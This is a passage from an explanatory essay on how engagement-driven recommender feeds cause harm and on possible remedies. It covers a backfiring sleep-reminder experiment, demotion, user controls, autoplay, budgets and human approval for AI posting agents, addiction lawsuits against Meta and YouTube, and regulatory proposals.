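A stricter procedure reaches the best possible state. In each round, the proxy contains the most and the least sensitive goods, and the machine must keep all the others constant. In the earlier feed example, where the squares of the four goods can add up to at most 100, two rounds are enough:

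| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| After optimising revenue and diversity | 5 | 1 | 5 | 7 | 18 |
| After optimising engagement quality and well-being | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

With the fixed proxy, total value peaked at 20 and then fell to 14.1. Here it reaches 20 and stays there, because no further trade would raise it.

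The proof assumes that the goods have diminishing returns, that the machine doesn't interfere with the revisions, and that the person knows how much each good currently matters. That last assumption is hard to meet for a platform that can hardly measure well-being. But revising a proxy takes less data than ranking by well-being directly, which requires a prediction for every video and viewer. For revisions, a platform could survey a few thousand people every quarter. A revision can also go wrong, as when Facebook cut the weight of reshares but left a high weight on comments.

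### Changing what the system selects

Exploration can correct a feed's errors about a viewer, as in the pottery example, and a wider selection can slow the feed's narrowing. Both also give the recommender more information about the viewer, which can make the feed harder to leave. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a field experiment in which this seems to have happened by accident.

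#### The sleep-reminder experiment

The experiment ran on one of China's largest short-video apps, which has more than 400 million daily users. A typical user receives about 400 videos a day and spends 1.8 hours on the app. The company had 28 celebrities record clips, mostly under thirty seconds, telling viewers in a friendly way that it was late and time to sleep.

From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the company randomly assigned 10 percent of its users to the campaign. If they opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m., the recommender added a small constant to the score of every reminder clip, making one more likely to appear in the feed. The boost ended for each person once a clip had appeared, so it changed at most one of the roughly 400 videos in a day's feed. Everyone else kept the usual ranking. Luo and colleagues followed 100,000 people from each group.

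Of the people assigned to the campaign, 18.5 percent received a reminder, compared with 2.3 percent of the others. The campaign group then used the app more:

| Measure | During the campaign | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Use between 1 and 5 a.m. | +14.75% | +3.6% to +6.9% for all eight weeks tracked |
| Total time on the app | +2.18% | About +1% for six weeks, then no clear difference |
| Total length of videos played | +2.71% | Smaller gains that lasted for weeks |
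| Time watching live streams | No clear difference | No clear difference |

These averages include everyone in the campaign group, most of whom never received a reminder. For people who received one because of the boost, Luo and colleagues estimate a rise in late-night use equal to 93 percent of the average for users without a reminder. That average includes many people who never opened the app at night, while only night-time users could get the boost. So the proportional rise among those who saw a clip was probably smaller, though still large for one short video.

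#### Why the reminder backfired

Luo and colleagues call their explanation "forced exploration". The recommender had underestimated some people's interest in celebrities, so it rarely showed them celebrity videos and collected little evidence that it was wrong. The reminders supplied that evidence when people responded to the clips, and the recommender kept using its updated estimate of their tastes after the campaign.

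The changes in people's feeds fit this account. In the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of recommendations about games was 3.9 percent higher than in the control group, astrology 3 percent higher and anime 2.5 percent higher. Books fell by 2.4 percent and cars by 1.8 percent. The categories that gained most tended to be those that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos before the experiment. People also became more likely to watch the recommended videos in almost every category, as they would if the app had become better at choosing for them.

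Because the company assigned people at random, the experiment is strong evidence that the campaign increased viewing. It is less certain that the recommender's learning explains the increase, because the researchers inferred that learning from the recommender's output. They can't rule out that the celebrities made people like the app more, although that should also have increased live-stream viewing. The share of celebrity videos rose most for people who had previously seen a moderate number of them, as the researchers' theory predicts, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

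The true effect may be larger than the estimates. Both groups shared one recommender, so data from the campaign group could also have changed the control group's feeds. The study didn't measure sleep or well-being, and some people may have enjoyed the extra videos. But the campaign increased late-night use, which it was meant to reduce.

The reminder was a video in the feed, so the recommender could treat people's reactions to it as information about their tastes. A platform could keep those reactions out of its training data, or show the reminder on a separate screen that interrupts the feed. The experiment tested neither option, but it shows that judging a remedy by how many people watch it can be misleading, because the campaign would have looked like a success by that measure.

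### Limiting exposure

#### Demotion

Demotion leaves a post online but lowers its ranking. Mark Zuckerberg gave the main argument for it in a 2018 note that Moehring and colleagues quote. He wrote that wherever Facebook drew the line between permitted and forbidden posts, people engaged more with posts close to it, even when they later said they disliked them. Stricter rules would therefore only move the problem to a new line. Demotion instead changes the ranking. If a borderline post has a score of 0.15 and an ordinary one 0.10, halving the borderline score to 0.075 puts the ordinary post first. Moehring and colleagues reject Zuckerberg's description of the pattern as natural, because ranking encourages creators to make borderline posts. If they are right, demotion could also lead creators to make fewer of them.

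In January 2019, YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer borderline videos, such as those promoting fake miracle cures or claiming that the earth is flat. People could still find them through searches and subscriptions. That December, the company said that American non-subscribers were spending an average of 70 percent less time watching these videos through recommendations.

YouTube chose the measure and the videos it covered, so outsiders can't easily check the figure. The figure also excludes viewing by subscribers, who accounted for most views of extremist channels in the 2020 recordings. If non-subscribers following recommendations had made up 10 of every 100 hours spent on such videos, cutting their viewing by 70 percent would have removed 7 hours. The change could protect newcomers while leaving most viewing unchanged.

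When platforms demote a post, they often don't tell people, as the eSafety Commissioner points out. Creators may therefore have no decision to appeal, and researchers can't measure how often demotion happens. Uploaders can also avoid demotion by using coded language that the software misses. The paper also describes anonymous accounts that re-upload misogynistic influencers' videos, which makes action against a single channel less effective.

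#### User controls

Viewers can correct the feed themselves by hiding posts, blocking accounts, muting words and choosing topics, but most don't. The eSafety Commissioner cites research by Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, in which only 26 percent of the users surveyed had ever used content controls, although seven in ten adults often saw content they considered harmful. Some users worried about missing posts their friends would see, and others doubted that the controls worked.

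Better design doesn't reliably get people to use feed controls. When Ofcom made the "hide post" button easier to find, people hid more posts but blocked and reported less. In another test, explaining how a control restricted content made 13- to 17-year-olds less likely to use it, perhaps because they were curious about what they would miss. These experiments measured whether people used the controls, but a control also has to change the feed. European Commission officials said that pressing "not interested" on TikTok stopped working after a while.

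A feed reset, which Instagram introduced in 2024, clears what the recommender has learned about someone, but the recommender then starts learning again with the same objective. Someone who lingers on the same videos after a reset could be back where they started in one sitting, judging by how quickly Amnesty International's new TikTok accounts filled with videos about mental health.

A filter for AI-generated videos can remove only those the platform can identify. If 30 of every 100 videos in a feed are AI-generated and 18 of those are labelled, a filter that removes every labelled video leaves 12 AI-generated videos among 82, or about 15 percent. The filter would halve the share of AI-generated videos, but uploaders who lose views because of a label have more reason to leave it off. The eSafety Commissioner says that social media platforms generally don't distinguish between AI-generated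 and human-made posts when they recommend content.

### Ending the output

#### Breaks and autoplay

A break lets viewers decide whether they still want to watch. In the two-selves model of Kleinberg and colleagues, a viewer with p at 0.95 and q at 0.9 watches an average of 10 useful videos and then 19 wasted ones on impulse. If the feed stops after every ten videos until the viewer deliberately chooses to continue, the average number of wasted videos falls to at most 7, which turns a net loss of 9 into a gain of at least 3.

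This assumes that people think at each break. Many may learn to tap "continue" without reading the message, and a platform could encourage this by showing a tempting picture of the next video beside the button. Breaks also interrupt people who are happy to go on. Still, some people want breaks. In a 2024 Australian report that the eSafety Commissioner cites, some young people said they felt trapped by endless content, and young people wanted the option to turn off infinite scroll.

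Turning autoplay off by default makes viewers choose each new video, while letting those who like autoplay turn it back on. It should also keep sleeping viewers from adding hours to the logged watch time. It mainly inconveniences people who use the app for background music or long playlists. Creators could get around it by joining many short clips into one long video.

A platform could also end the feed when no remaining video reaches a minimum predicted survey rating, and tell the user that it has nothing more to recommend. The feed would then stop based on an estimate of value, though a platform that doesn't want to lose viewing time could set the minimum very low.

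#### Limits for AI agents

An agent doesn't need to be protected from its own impulses, so breaks designed for viewers don't help. The nearest equivalent is permission that expires unless the agent's owner renews it. Other remedies carry over more directly:

| Remedy | Use on a feed | Use with an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Survey-based objective | Rank by whether viewers found a video worthwhile | Works if the answers come from people and not from other agents |
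| Demotion | Reduce a post's reach | Works in the same way, whoever made the post |
| Autoplay off | Make the viewer start each video | Make the owner start each run |
| Posting limit | Cap uploads per account | Works only if the owner can't add accounts |
| Spending budget | Little use, since viewers rarely pay per video | Ends the output when the money runs out |
| Human approval | Review posts that are about to spread widely | Review posts before the agent publishes them |

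Moltbook's changes suggest that hard limits, such as a spending budget, affect agents faster than advice does. If each visit costs one cent, a $10 budget covers 1,000 visits, or about three weeks for an agent that wakes every half-hour. But the budget has to be separate from what the agent earns. If those 1,000 visits earned $12 that the agent could spend, its budget would grow and it would never have to stop producing content.

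Unlike a budget, human approval lets someone judge each post's value, but it takes a lot of time. If reading a post takes one minute, checking one agent's 48 posts a day takes 48 minutes. Someone with 88 agents, the average on Moltbook by one count, would need about 70 hours a day, and would probably start approving posts unread.

The eSafety Commissioner suggests that platforms use human review as a "circuit breaker" for content at risk of being amplified. If 10 of 1,000 uploads are about to become hits, reviewers need to check only those 10. This would delay some urgent news, and uploaders could avoid review by publishing many near-copies that each stay below the threshold. It would still remove much of the advantage of mass-producing content, because uploaders who rely on a few large hits would need a reviewer to approve each one.

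### Pressure from courts and regulators

Platforms have little commercial reason to adopt remedies that reduce viewing, but courts and regulators can change that. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube had been a substantial factor in harming Kaley, a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. The jury awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026). TikTok and Snapchat's owner, Snap, had settled before the trial. A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had set a $375 million penalty for Meta in a case brought by the state.

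Six million dollars is trivial for either company, but thousands of similar lawsuits are pending. If 2,000 of them ended with the same award, the total would be $12 billion.

In June, the trial judge refused to overturn the Los Angeles verdict or grant a new trial, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Meta and Google both filed notices of appeal in July. Meta said that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". One of YouTube's main arguments at trial was that it isn't a social media platform, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

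Later cases have not produced another verdict. A Florida teenager dropped a lawsuit against Meta days before trial, after YouTube, TikTok and Snap had settled (Constantin, 2026, *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case*). A second Los Angeles trial was to examine features such as endless scrolling (CBS News, *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial*). Meta settled during jury selection (Law360, *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*), and Snap, the last remaining defendant, settled too (CBS News, *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial*).

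In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from liability for what other people post, so Kaley's lawyers concentrated on infinite scroll and autoplay. If the verdict stands, companies will have a stronger reason to add stopping points than to change how they rank content.

#### Proposals for regulation

The Moehring and colleagues report, written for the Knight-Georgetown Institute, aims at the ranking itself. It asks governments to require:

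- **Disclosure.** Platforms would publish the data their recommenders use, how they measure long-term value to users, and the metrics by which they judge their product teams.
- **Choice.** Every platform would offer at least one feed designed for long-term value, and minors would get such a feed by default.
- **Holdout experiments.** Platforms would run these continuously, publish the overall results and let independent auditors check them.

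Disclosing how a company judges its staff may be the most useful of these requirements, since a team whose bonus depends on the time users spend will probably find ways to increase it. A company could publish one set of metrics and use another, so the proposal suggests auditing them. The plan for ranking weights would reveal less, because platforms would report only which quarter of the range each weight falls in. That might show that comments count heavily, but not whether their weight is above 7, the point at which the alarming tap-water video outranks the calm one.

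The Australian government has committed to a digital duty of care, which will require platforms to take steps to prevent foreseeable harm. In May 2026, the eSafety Commissioner argued that users shouldn't bear the burden of making feeds safe, and that companies should assess the risks of their recommenders before harm occurs. Australia also requires some services to keep out children under 16, and since March 2026 the criteria for deciding which ones have included recommender features and endless feeds.

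In Europe, the Commission's preliminary findings against TikTok could lead to changes in both its ranking and its infinite scroll.

### Objections

#### Free expression

A ranking determines which speech people see, so a government that dictates the ranking may be regulating speech. Even a case about design can become one about content, because few people would scroll for hours through a feed with nothing they wanted to watch. During the Los Angeles trial, Meta and YouTube repeatedly objected that the evidence was straying into what users had posted. Some of the companies' critics have doubts too. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) calls Meta a terrible company but urges people who welcomed the verdicts to consider what they are supporting.

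The free-speech objection is weaker against some remedies than others. A rule that platforms must demote certain opinions would directly affect speech, while an autoplay setting applies to every video whatever its message. Moehring and colleagues limited their proposals for the United States with the First Amendment in mind. They would require a platform to disclose how it measures long-term value, but wouldn't tell it which measure to use. For other countries, they go further and suggest that platforms measure and publish the harm their recommenders do to people at risk.

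#### Lost personalisation

Some laws try to weaken the loop by restricting how platforms use personal data. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling. These feeds are usually chronological or show everyone similar material. They are often hard to find, and few people use them.

Moehring and colleagues think such rules are misdirected. Personalisation helps people find posts in their own language or about an uncommon hobby, and a platform also needs it to predict what each person would say in a survey. Newest-first feeds reward accounts that post constantly, so an AI agent could fill one by posting every few minutes, without learning anything about its audience. If people try a poor alternative and switch back, the platform can claim that they prefer engagement ranking.

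#### Lost revenue

When a remedy ends sessions that viewers would rather not continue, the platform loses revenue from the ads it would have shown them. Some of this loss may be temporary, as it was when YouTube ranked tabloid-style videos lower, and platforms have their own reasons to adopt remedies with only temporary losses. Other remedies drive users away, as Facebook found when it demoted posts that people considered bad for the world. Those remedies may need a rule that binds every platform, so that no company loses viewers to competitors by acting alone.
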